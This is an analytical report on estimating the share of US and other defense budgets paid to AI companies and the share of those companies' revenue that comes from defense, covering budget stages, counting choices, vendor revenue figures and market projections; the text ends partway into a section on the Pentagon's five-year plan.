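# Forecasting how much defense spending goes to AI companies

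## What exactly is being forecast?

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence from several kinds of company. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run the models. Defense software firms such as Palantir write the programs that analysts and commanders use, and drone makers sell aircraft, boats and vehicles that can steer themselves. The term "AI vendor" covers any company that earns money from AI models, AI software, AI computing or AI-controlled systems. The military customer with the largest budget is the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon"), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

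Two numbers describe how much the armed forces and AI companies matter to each other. The budget share is the fraction of a country's defense spending that goes to AI vendors. The revenue share is the fraction of one vendor's revenue that comes from defense customers. The same payment counts toward both, but the defense budget and the vendor's revenue can differ enormously. If the Pentagon places a $1 billion order with a software firm whose sales that year, including the order, are $2 billion, the order is 0.1% of a $1 trillion defense budget but half of the firm's revenue.

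A simple equation ties the two together. Multiply each vendor's total sales by its revenue share, add up the results for all vendors, and divide by the defense budget:

budget share = (revenue share₁ × sales₁ + revenue share₂ × sales₂ + …) ÷ defense spending

The equation holds for one country's budget if the revenue shares count only sales to that country's military and no sale appears in two vendors' accounts. The budget share and the revenue share can move in opposite directions. Suppose the firm in the example doubles its defense sales to $2 billion while its civilian sales grow from $1 billion to $8 billion. Its contribution to the budget share doubles, but its revenue share drops from 50% to 20%. Forecasting whether AI companies will come to depend on the military therefore requires a forecast of their other sales as well as of military AI spending.

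### From request to revenue

News reports use "spending" for any of several amounts of money, from what the government requests to what a company is paid, and these amounts can be far apart. In a hypothetical program, the Pentagon asks for $100 million for an AI system, Congress provides $80 million, and the Pentagon signs orders for $50 million by the end of the year. By then, the vendor has done $25 million worth of the work, and the Treasury has paid it $20 million.

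The $100 million is a request, part of the budget the President sends Congress each year. The Government Accountability Office describes the contents of that budget as "proposals for congressional consideration". The $80 million is an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose. The Constitution forbids withdrawing money from the Treasury without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress also passes a National Defense Authorization Act most years. Its dollar figures mislead many readers because the act sets policy and only "implies a level of funding", as Seamus Daniels writes in CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

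A forecast that counts the Pentagon's budget request as spending would currently include a very large amount of money that Congress has not appropriated. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Two months into the year, Congress had passed no full-year defense appropriation, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

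The next step is an obligation, which is the $50 million in the example. The government incurs one when it signs an order or otherwise legally commits to pay. Agencies often take years to reach this step. The Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion in appropriated money that it had not yet obligated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). That is nearly half as much as the new money it received for the year.

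The $20 million is an outlay, the check or electronic transfer that settles an obligation. Outlays also lag, because, as GAO explains, an agency has five more fiscal years after the deadline for new commitments to pay the bills it has already incurred. Outlays in any one year therefore reflect several years' decisions, and a jump in appropriations shows up in them slowly.

The vendor records its revenue, $25 million here, in its own accounts. Companies generally book revenue as they deliver the product or service, which may be before or after they are paid. Many also end their fiscal year in December, while the federal fiscal year ends in September. Even a perfect record of government outlays would therefore not exactly match a vendor's annual report.

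A contract ceiling is the most an agency may order under a contract, and it belongs to none of these stages. If the invented program had a ceiling of $500 million, the vendor's press release would probably lead with that number, even though the Pentagon had committed only a tenth of it and did not have to order more. Multi-year totals also need care. In 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, awarded the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year program valued at $800 million. That is $160 million a year if spread evenly, but the total does not show how much the center later ordered.

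### What counts as AI

After choosing a stage, a forecaster still has to decide which purchases to count. For example, two parties added up the AI spending in the Pentagon's research budget request for fiscal 2021, and one total was almost six times the other.

The higher figure, $5.0 billion, appears in the *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), which took it from Bloomberg Government, a firm that sells data on federal contracts and budgets. Its analysts searched all 7,057 line items in the research request for more than a dozen AI-related keywords, found 305 matching programs and added up their budgets. The lower figure, $841 million, is the Pentagon's own, from the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020).

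Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of deciding where an AI system ends and another system begins. If a drone program mentions machine learning, a keyword count may include the cost of the whole program, even the airframe, although the AI software is a small part of it. The two largest entries on the Bloomberg Government list fit this explanation, since it is unlikely that all of their money went to AI. The largest was an Army program for "rapid capability development and maturation" at $284.2 million, followed by one for countering weapons of mass destruction at $265.2 million. Both ranked above Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI effort, which uses software to identify objects in drone footage.

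The Pentagon's $841 million excludes autonomy ($1.7 billion) and cloud computing ($789 million), which it listed separately. Adding them gives $3.3 billion, so these two exclusions could account for more than half of the gap, if the keyword search picked up the same programs. The remaining $1.7 billion or so would then be programs that mention AI but aren't mainly about it.

Still, the narrow count is not simply a subset of the broad one. Bloomberg Government credited the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with $132.1 million, while the center's director, Jack Shanahan, spoke of $290 million, according to FedScoop's *White House budget proposes boost for military’s AI*. One likely reason is that Bloomberg Government searched only research accounts, and an office can also draw on operating money. For DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, the keyword count is higher, at $568.4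 million against the department's $459 million. The official figures are also puzzling. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2020) describes the AI line as continuing the center and Project Maven. If the $841 million line also contains DARPA's $459 million, then DARPA and the center take up $749 million of it. That leaves $92 million, which is too little for the $250.1 million that Bloomberg Government found for Maven. I would not treat either total as the true one.

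Three choices do most of the work in any such count:

- **The airframe.** Take a $100,000 drone whose navigation and targeting software accounts for $10,000 of the price. A count of AI technology records $10,000. A count of money reaching AI vendors records $100,000, since the drone maker receives all of it. For questions about company income the second is the right one, but it makes the budget share depend heavily on how many drones a military buys.
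- **Cloud hosting.** A cloud provider's servers may run a language model in the morning and a payroll system in the afternoon. Only the first is AI computing, and a bill for hosting may not separate them. In the fiscal 2021 request, counting the cloud line as AI would have nearly doubled the Pentagon's own figure.
- **Subcontracts.** A federal contract record names the company that signed with the government, known as the prime contractor. In 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center hired Deloitte to build a $106 million cloud environment. Whatever Deloitte then paid a cloud provider or software firm would appear in the contract data as Deloitte's money. A frontier lab that sells through a larger contractor can thus have real defense revenue and almost no visible defense contracts.

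Counting contracts instead of budget lines avoids some of these problems but creates others. Bloomberg Government also searched federal contract transactions, using product codes and more than 100 AI keywords, and found that the Pentagon spent $1.4 billion on AI-related contracts in fiscal 2020. A comparable keyword search of that year's research budget found $5.0 billion, and the Pentagon's own AI figure was about $780 million. The contract figure is closer to what companies received, since research budgets also pay for government laboratories and staff. But Zhang and colleagues warn that vendors may add fashionable keywords to their proposals, so that some contracts counted as AI involve little of it.

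All of these counts leave out secret programs, at least in part. The denominator includes classified spending because Congress folds it into the public totals of the defense bill, but keyword searches cover only unclassified descriptions. This lowers any public estimate of the budget share by an amount nobody outside the government can check.

These definitions have come to matter more since 2021. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups AI with low-cost drones and defenses against drones under a single $102.5 billion heading in the fiscal 2027 request, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

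### A share of what?

The denominator is also a choice. The widest option is the whole defense budget, which has two reasonable values for fiscal 2026. The annual defense appropriations act provided $839.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the Pentagon's enacted total at $1.01 trillion, presumably because it also includes military construction and reconciliation funding, which is one-time money that Congress can pass by simple majority outside the annual bills. Congress gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion in reconciliation funding in July 2025. The law dates it to fiscal 2025, the Pentagon counted $113.3 billion of it toward its fiscal 2026 request, and agencies may obligate it through fiscal 2029. Which year's denominator to include it in is a judgment call, and a careless choice can create a false jump in the budget share.

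Much of the whole budget could never go to a technology company. Military pay and benefits alone took $193.3 billion in fiscal 2026. A narrower denominator includes only procurement ($167.5 billion) and research and development ($145.9 billion), for a total of $313.4 billion. This suits questions about weapons and new technology, though it leaves out the operating accounts, which the services use to pay for many software subscriptions and cloud bills. The third option is contract spending, which is everything the Pentagon obligates to outside companies from any account, about $445 billion in fiscal 2024. In principle, this is the best denominator for the budget share, because the numerator also consists of payments to companies.

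The table shows what an invented $10 billion a year for AI vendors would amount to under each.

| Denominator | Amount | $10 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, annual appropriations act (fiscal 2026) | $839.2 billion | 1.2% |
| Whole budget, all enacted money (fiscal 2026) | $1.01 trillion | 1.0% |
| Procurement plus research, annual act (fiscal 2026) | $313.4 billion | 3.2% |
| Contract spending (fiscal 2024) | about $445 billion | 2.2% |

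The spread gets much wider with the broad and narrow numerators from fiscal 2021. The Pentagon's $841 million was 0.12% of its total request of $705.4 billion, while Bloomberg Government's $5.0 billion was 4.7% of the $106.6 billion research request. The second share is about 40 times the first, though both describe the same budget request.

The denominator also needs a forecast. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $756.8 billion for procurement and research, counting reconciliation money. If Congress approved all of it, the same $10 billion paid to vendors would fall to 1.3% of the total.

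### Revenue is only part of a lab's financing

For most companies, the share of revenue that comes from defense is a fair measure of how much they depend on it. It works less well for frontier labs, which also sell shares and borrow, often in very large amounts, to pay for computing before the income from it arrives. For example, a hypothetical lab might have $10 billion of revenue, $1 billion of it from defense, and raise another $40 billion from investors in the same year. Defense would account for 10% of its revenue but only 2% of the money it took in.

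Defense money can also reach AI companies as capital. The fiscal 2027 request includes $20 billion to support lending by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, and $1 billion for a new investment fund whose possible targets include AI hardware. A loan or share purchase from either would help finance a company without adding to its revenue, so the revenue share would not count it. Defense money may also help indirectly, if private investors put in more because they expect military sales later. No one's accounts would show this effect separately, so a forecaster could only guess at its size.

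## How much do AI companies earn from defense today?

Defense software firms and drone makers depend on military customers far more than frontier labs do. Palantir gets about 41% of its revenue from the US government. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, sells almost entirely to governments. Publicly recorded Pentagon payments to OpenAI equal about 0.01% of the company's yearly sales. Together, AI vendors probably receive between 0.3% and 1.4% of the US defense budget.

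The table gives the best recent figure for each vendor. The amounts can't simply be added because they come from different stages of the spending process and some include civilian agencies.

| Vendor | Type | Amount | Kind of figure | Share of vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | $5.5 million | Pentagon obligations on public record | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | $200 million over two years | Contract ceiling | 0.25% a year |
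| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Over $500 million | Run rate expected for 2026, whole public sector | About 1% |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Over $150 million | Run rate, existing and expected Pentagon contracts | About 0.3% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Rocket and satellite company that owns a frontier lab | $3.9 billion | 2025 revenue, all US agencies | 20.9% |
| Palantir | Defense software firm | $953 million | Revenue in one quarter of 2026, all US agencies | 41% |
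| Anduril | Drone maker | About $1 billion | 2024 revenue, all customers | Close to 100% |
| Google | Cloud provider and frontier lab | $48 million | Contract value, one Pentagon agency | About 0.01% |

### The four prototype agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to build prototypes of military AI tools. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025). All four were "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that fall outside the normal procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes.

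The Pentagon committed about 1% of that money at the start. When it announced OpenAI's award, it had legally obligated just under $2 million (Breaking Defense, 2025). The total was still $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. By then, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its listed value by one dollar.

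The other three agreements also started with $1,999,998 each, according to HigherGov's records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting entity, since its agreement has the next number in the series and xAI is the only one of the four announced labs left over. The four agreements together started with about $8 million in obligations, against $800 million in ceilings. The records for these three date from August 2025, so they would not include any money the Pentagon added later.

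There is some reason to think it added more. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the labs agreed to provide their best models, brief officials on where AI is heading, train military staff and take part in simulated crises. Later versions added more products, but the government blacked out their descriptions. A February 2026 amendment also lets OpenAI station its engineers with combat commands.

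The Intercept's account of the contracts doesn't include payment amounts. A growing list of work usually costs more, but the recorded total for OpenAI was unchanged a month after the February amendment. The amendment may have added no money, or the Pentagon may be paying under another agreement that is harder to find. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes separate 2026 deals the Pentagon made with OpenAI, xAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia to use AI on classified networks.

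Public records of these agreements are also poor. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. In early 2026 the government also began requiring a login to search the older contract database that does include them. In Poulson's example, Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, awarded OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training" in October 2025. HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, so on the public record this contract has brought OpenAI more money than the better-known "$200 million" one.

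The two awards total $5.5 million. OpenAI's run-rate revenue, meaning its recent sales scaled up to a year, was over $40 billion in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The recorded defense money is about 0.01% of that. If the Pentagon had spent the $200 million ceiling evenly over two years, each year's spending would have been 0.25% of that revenue.

### What Anthropic expected to earn

The best evidence of a frontier lab's government revenue comes from court filings in the lawsuit over the Pentagon's March 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar its products. In the filings, company executives described the likely losses. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected annual recurring revenue of more than $500 million from public-sector customers in 2026. According to a Reuters summary of the filings published by The Standard, he estimated that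 more than $150 million of this was tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts. The case was still under appeal in late October, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The share of Anthropic's revenue this represents depends on the date, because sales have grown quickly. In March, the latest reported run rate was about $19 billion, which Poulson quotes from the Financial Times. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an estimated run rate of $80 billion at the end of October. If fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's $17.0 billion, the year's total will be about $50 billion.

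| Compared with | Public sector, $500 million | Pentagon contracts, $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate in March 2026, $19 billion | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Projected 2026 revenue, $50 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026, $80 billion | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In about seven months, growth in Anthropic's other business reduced the same expected defense income to a quarter of its former share.

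Anthropic had a reason to estimate high in its filings, because it was trying to convince a judge that the ban would do serious damage. Ramasamy's figures also include contracts that the Pentagon had not yet signed, but they may leave out some sales that depend on the military. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. He also expected the company to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon.

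Ramasamy's $150 million is 75 times the $2 million in the public record of Anthropic's prototype agreement. Besides the unsigned contracts, the gap probably exists because the Pentagon mostly buys Claude, Anthropic's model, through other companies. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, relied on Claude, according to Poulson. In such a case, only Palantir appears in the contract data. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

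Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, provides another check. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. Anthropic reported no customer above 10% for the first nine months of 2026, although its five largest together provided about 25%. This rules out heavy dependence on the government, but 10% of revenue for that period is $3.3 billion, so the government's share could still be far larger than the court filings imply. Revenue from government sales through a reseller may also be attributed to the reseller instead of the government.

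Anthropic's prospectus lists two unnamed customers that each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools built on models like Claude. Each would have brought Anthropic more revenue in 2025 than the entire public sector was expected to bring in 2026.

### GenAI.mil

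The Pentagon's most widely available AI product is GenAI.mil, a website where military staff can use commercial chatbots. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on the site, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT mainly for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

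GenAI.mil has 3 million potential users. OpenAI normally charges government customers $15 per user per month. At that price, licenses for all 3 million would cost $540 million a year, about 1.4% of OpenAI's August run rate.

The labs have probably earned far less than that. Vincent's report gives no prices for the portal, but the labs' deals with the rest of the government suggest heavy discounts. GSA (2025), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1. A month later, GSA announced Grok at $0.42 per agency. Under a new government-wide deal in September 2026, OpenAI waives the license fee and halves its usage charges. The terms for GenAI.mil may be different.

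GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. It probably measures savings against list prices, in which case vendors gave up roughly that much to get their products into use. Now that the first offers are expiring, vendors are moving toward charging by usage. How much people use the portal and what vendors charge for that usage are therefore much better guides to revenue than the number of people with access.

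### SpaceX, which now owns a frontier lab

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so one frontier lab now belongs to a large government contractor. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was about $18.7 billion, including xAI and its social network, X. US government agencies accounted for 20.9% of that, or about $3.9 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*.

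Very little of SpaceX's government revenue was for AI. Washington Technology's account of the prospectus does not split the revenue between rockets, satellites and AI, but its examples are nearly all about space. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger missions in the main national security launch program and all five US cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. It also sells the government Starshield, a military version of its Starlink satellite network. The only xAI money in the federal records above is the $2 million prototype obligation, which would be 0.05% of SpaceX's government revenue.

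Part of the $3.9 billion comes from NASA and other civilian agencies, so the defense share of SpaceX's revenue is lower than 20.9%. The merger also added xAI and X to the revenue total without changing the government's purchases, and Washington Technology notes that the government's share would probably be higher without them.

The AI portion may be harder to isolate from now on. The supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil is called Starshield AI, which shares a brand with SpaceX's military satellites. If SpaceX sells the two together, the price of the AI may not appear anywhere.

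### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir has the best public accounts of any AI vendor with a large defense business. Its revenue rose 96% from a year earlier to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026). Businesses worldwide paid $1.168 billion of the $2.313 billion total, according to *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a report on the earnings call by the Chinese financial site 金融界. That leaves $1.145 billion, or 49.5%, from governments.

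Customers in the United States paid Palantir $1.937 billion, of which $984 million came from US businesses. The remaining $953 million, or 41% of total revenue, came from US government agencies. Foreign governments paid about $192 million. This was the first quarter in which Palantir's US business customers paid more than the US government. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) also reported this change.

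Multiplying Palantir's quarterly US government revenue by four gives an annual run rate of $3.8 billion. This is probably more than the company earned from the government during fiscal 2026, because its total sales rose 20% in the last quarter alone. The run rate also includes civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's part is at most $3.8 billion.

Anduril is private and publishes much less. It makes drones, drone interceptors, surveillance towers and the software that connects them, and sells mostly to the US military, US border authorities and allied armed forces. The company says its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion, double the year before. Extrapolating that growth would put its 2026 revenue at about $4 billion. All of Anduril's revenue counts toward the budget share, including hardware sales.

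### What cloud providers' records leave out

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing to the Pentagon. Forecasters can see many of the individual orders, but it is much less clear what the Pentagon bought. For example, HigherGov lists a Google order of up to $6.8 million from a Navy technology command under the Pentagon's shared cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with the description "Enterprise cloud offerings". HigherGov's record of another Google order under the same contract, for $3.7 million, gives the buyer, dates and amount, but not enough information to tell how much of the computing ran AI models.

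Larger deals also mix AI with other services. Google Cloud describes a $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the military's supply chain, as an "AI-ready cloud foundation". Some of that money will pay for AI tools, but most probably goes to storage and ordinary software. Even if all of it were for AI and Google booked it in a single year, it would be about 0.01% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is more than $400 billion.

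Company accounts don't help much either, since Amazon and Microsoft do not report defense revenue separately. But their total sales limit how much defense revenue could matter to them. Amazon takes in more than $600 billion a year, so $1 billion of Pentagon business would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

A forecaster who adds up several vendors' defense revenue also has to avoid counting the same money twice. When a military office uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, it pays Amazon, which passes part of the payment to Anthropic. Both companies may record revenue from that one payment.

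### Vendors outside the United States

Public figures for other countries are scarcer. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the French frontier lab, but didn't give a price. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so even a published value would have been closer to a ceiling than to revenue. Helsing, a German company that makes strike drones and AI software for fighter jets, is more like Anduril. Its customers are armed forces, so defense must make up close to 100% of its revenue.

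In China, the military can use a lab's models without paying the lab. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese labs, release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military units that year had mentioned DeepSeek. A contractor that won one of them could install the model and keep the whole payment. DeepSeek could therefore become very important to the Chinese military while its own defense revenue stayed near zero. An army's use of a model is weak evidence about the developer's income, especially if the model has open weights.

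### The US budget share

The US figures add up to about $3 billion to $14 billion a year, or 0.3% to 1.4% of the Pentagon's $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026. Several inputs are rough assumptions.

| Vendor group | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $0.01 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Palantir | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Anduril | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Cloud providers, AI only | $0.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
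| Other contractors doing AI work | $0 | $2.9 billion |
| Total | $3.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Share of $1.01 trillion | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The low figure for frontier labs is the $11.5 million in recorded obligations, made up of $8 million under the four prototype agreements and $3.5 million from Cyber Command. The high figure assumes the Pentagon spends the full $800 million in ceilings over two years, or $400 million a year, and pays another $540 million a year for chatbot licenses at list price. Ramasamy's estimate of $150 million for Anthropic alone suggests the actual amount is well above the low figure.

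The high estimate for Palantir counts its entire US government run rate as military, and the low estimate counts half. The range for Anduril runs from its 2024 revenue to the $4 billion it would earn if its revenue doubled twice more. Both Anduril figures include some sales to foreign governments and US border authorities.

The cloud figures are the weakest. They start from the $789 million the Pentagon listed for cloud computing in its fiscal 2021 request. The low estimate counts a tenth of that as AI. The high estimate assumes cloud spending has tripled since then and counts all of it as AI.

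The last group consists of consultancies and other firms that build AI systems for the military. The low estimate leaves them out, which is certainly too strict. The high estimate draws on *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which found 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year. Defense Department contracts made up 98.9% of the total potential value, so they probably account for nearly all of the obligations too.

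The same count works as a check on the low estimate, since $2.9 billion is almost exactly the low total. The match is partly luck, because a keyword search misses drone and software orders whose descriptions never mention AI but includes consulting work that the low estimate excludes. Denford and colleagues also write that two industry categories cover 98% of federal AI spending, but the obligations they give for those categories add up to only about $0.6 billion. They note that many contracts have no category yet, which might explain the difference.

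Obligations rose from $675 million in the previous batch of contracts, which covers January 2022 to September 2023, to $7.2 billion in the newer one. Denford and colleagues describe this as a 966% increase, but the newer batch covers a longer period. Per year, obligations rose roughly sevenfold, from about $0.4 billion to $2.9 billion. The potential value of the newer contracts is $91.8 billion, nearly 13 times what agencies have obligated. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate this potential value. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and none of the five is a frontier lab.

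A reasonable central guess is between 0.5% and 1% of the budget. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, given its omissions and its old figure for Anduril. The high estimate uses the maximum for every group and counts some Palantir contracts twice, because they also appear in the keyword search. The full range is 0.7% to 3.1% of contract spending alone, which is about $445 billion.

Frontier labs receive less than 0.1% of the defense budget even in the high estimate. Decisions about which companies to count could change the total more than any new contract with a lab. Both estimates leave out SpaceX's rockets and satellites, although SpaceX now owns xAI and so technically counts as an AI vendor. Including all of its government revenue would add up to 0.4 percentage points. The estimates also omit long-established makers of military drones, such as General Atomics, whose aircraft fly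 partly on their own. As those companies add more autonomy, forecasters will have to decide when to start counting their sales, and that decision alone could sharply raise AI companies' share of the budget.

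## What do published projections of military AI spending say, and how are they made?

Market-research firms estimate the world market for military AI at between $10 billion and $22 billion in 2026 and project that it will reach between about $15 billion and about $51 billion in 2030. The firms typically estimate current sales and apply a constant growth rate, so modest differences at the start become large ones by the end. Forecasters can also use the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, companies' statements about future government sales, and counts of federal AI contracts, though each is prone to different errors.

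### Six estimates of one market

Market-research firms usually publish a few headline numbers for free and charge thousands of dollars for the full report. A single-user copy of 360iResearch's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Market* costs $3,939. The Business Research Company's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Global Market Report 2026* costs $4,490, and the firm advertises its data as suitable for "internal and external presentations". Many buyers are presumably companies that sell to the military and want to show investors a large, growing market, which gives research firms a reason to publish high projections.

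The firms also count different things. Hardware, including radars and battlefield computers, is the largest part of the total in Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial Intelligence in Military Market Size, Share, and Industry Analysis*. The Business Research Company counts drones, sensors and services such as facial recognition. Software is the largest part in MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Military Market Size & Share* and in Mathur's *Military AI Market Size, Share, Growth, Trends and Forecast 2026-2035*, published by DataM Intelligence. Visiongain's *Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Market Report 2026-2036* counts only intelligence agencies and special operations forces as end users. Yet its 2026 figure is 45% higher than that of 360iResearch, which covers armies, navies and air forces.

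| Firm | Starting figure | End figure | Stated growth per year | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune Business Insights | $18.75 billion (2025) | $101.02 billion (2034) | 20.7% | $22.4 billion | about $48 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets | $9.2 billion (2023) | $38.8 billion (2028) | 33.3% | about $22 billion | about $51 billion |
| Visiongain | $14.49 billion (2026) | $45.18 billion (2036) | 12.0% | $14.5 billion | about $23 billion |
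| The Business Research Company | $11.53 billion (2025) | $28.67 billion (2030) | 20.1% | $13.8 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Mathur | $9.82 billion (2025) | $41.58 billion (2035) | 17.4% | about $11 billion | about $20 billion |
| 360iResearch | $9.25 billion (2025) | $18.52 billion (2032) | 10.4% | $10.0 billion | about $15 billion |

The figures marked "about" assume steady growth between the numbers each firm published. The 2030 figure for MarketsandMarkets also uses the firm's projection that the market will pass $100 billion by 2035. The highest estimate is 2.2 times the lowest in 2026 and 3.4 times the lowest in 2030.

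Some of the projections are inconsistent or use an old starting year. Mathur's published figure for 2035, $41.58 billion, fits nine years of growth at the stated rate, but ten years would give about $49 billion. MarketsandMarkets updated its projection in May 2026 but still started from 2023, so two of the five forecast years had already passed.

360iResearch changed its estimate the most. The previous edition of its report, which the report reseller GII also lists, put the market at $17.35 billion in 2025 and $41.28 billion in 2032. The newer edition cuts the 2025 figure by 47% and the 2032 figure by 55%. The firm must have changed its definition or method, because militaries did not halve their AI purchases between the two editions.

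The firms' US figures also differ. Fortune Business Insights' percentages imply a US market of about $7.1 billion in 2025, while GII's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Military Market to Reach US$29.0 Billion* gives $3.9 billion for 2024. Both fall within the $3 billion to $14 billion a year estimated above for Pentagon payments to AI vendors, but this is weak confirmation because the range is wide and includes Anduril's hardware.

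### How the arithmetic works

These projections all rest on the same formula:

future market = current market × (1 + growth rate)^number of years

A firm can estimate the current market from the top down, by assuming that AI accounts for a certain share of all military spending, or from the bottom up, by adding vendors' sales. 360iResearch lists both approaches. Top-down estimates are very sensitive to the assumed share. World military spending was $2.718 trillion in 2024, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI that Mathur cites. An AI share of 0.34% of that total gives 360iResearch's 2025 figure, and a share of 0.69% gives the one from Fortune Business Insights. Either share would be hard to disprove from public records.

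The growth rate matters even more over a long period. Suppose the military AI market is $10 billion today under a narrow definition that covers only software, and $20 billion under a wider one that also covers the drones and sensors that run the software. The table shows the market after ten years.

| Growth per year | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25.9 billion | $51.9 billion |
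| 15% | $40.5 billion | $80.9 billion |
| 20% | $61.9 billion | $123.8 billion |

Adding five percentage points to the growth rate raises the projection under the narrow definition by more than half, and doubling the starting figure doubles every projection. Adding ten points and using the wider definition raises the projected market from $26 billion to $124 billion, without any new information about what militaries plan to buy.

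Fortune Business Insights projects a military AI market of $101 billion in 2034, while Value Market Research's *Global AI In Military Market Size, Share, Trends & Growth Analysis Report* projects $34.1 billion. Fortune Business Insights starts from a 2025 figure that is 1.7 times higher and projects 5.4-fold growth by 2034, compared with threefold growth in the other report. The starting figure and the growth rate each account for about half of the gap.

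A constant growth rate also cannot account for sudden political decisions. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That total, which includes $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal", is more than twice the table's highest estimate for the whole world in 2026. Most of these growth curves will probably be too low if Congress funds even a quarter of the request, though they may look accurate, for reasons unrelated to the firms' methods, if it funds none.

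### The Pentagon's five-year plan

The closest thing to an official forecast is the Future Years Defense Program, a five-year spending plan that normally accompanies the Pentagon's budget request. Under the fiscal 2025 plan, the Pentagon's budget would grow only 1.9% in total after inflation, from $850 billion in 2025 to $866 billion in 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Long-Term Implications of the 2025 Future Years Defense Program*.

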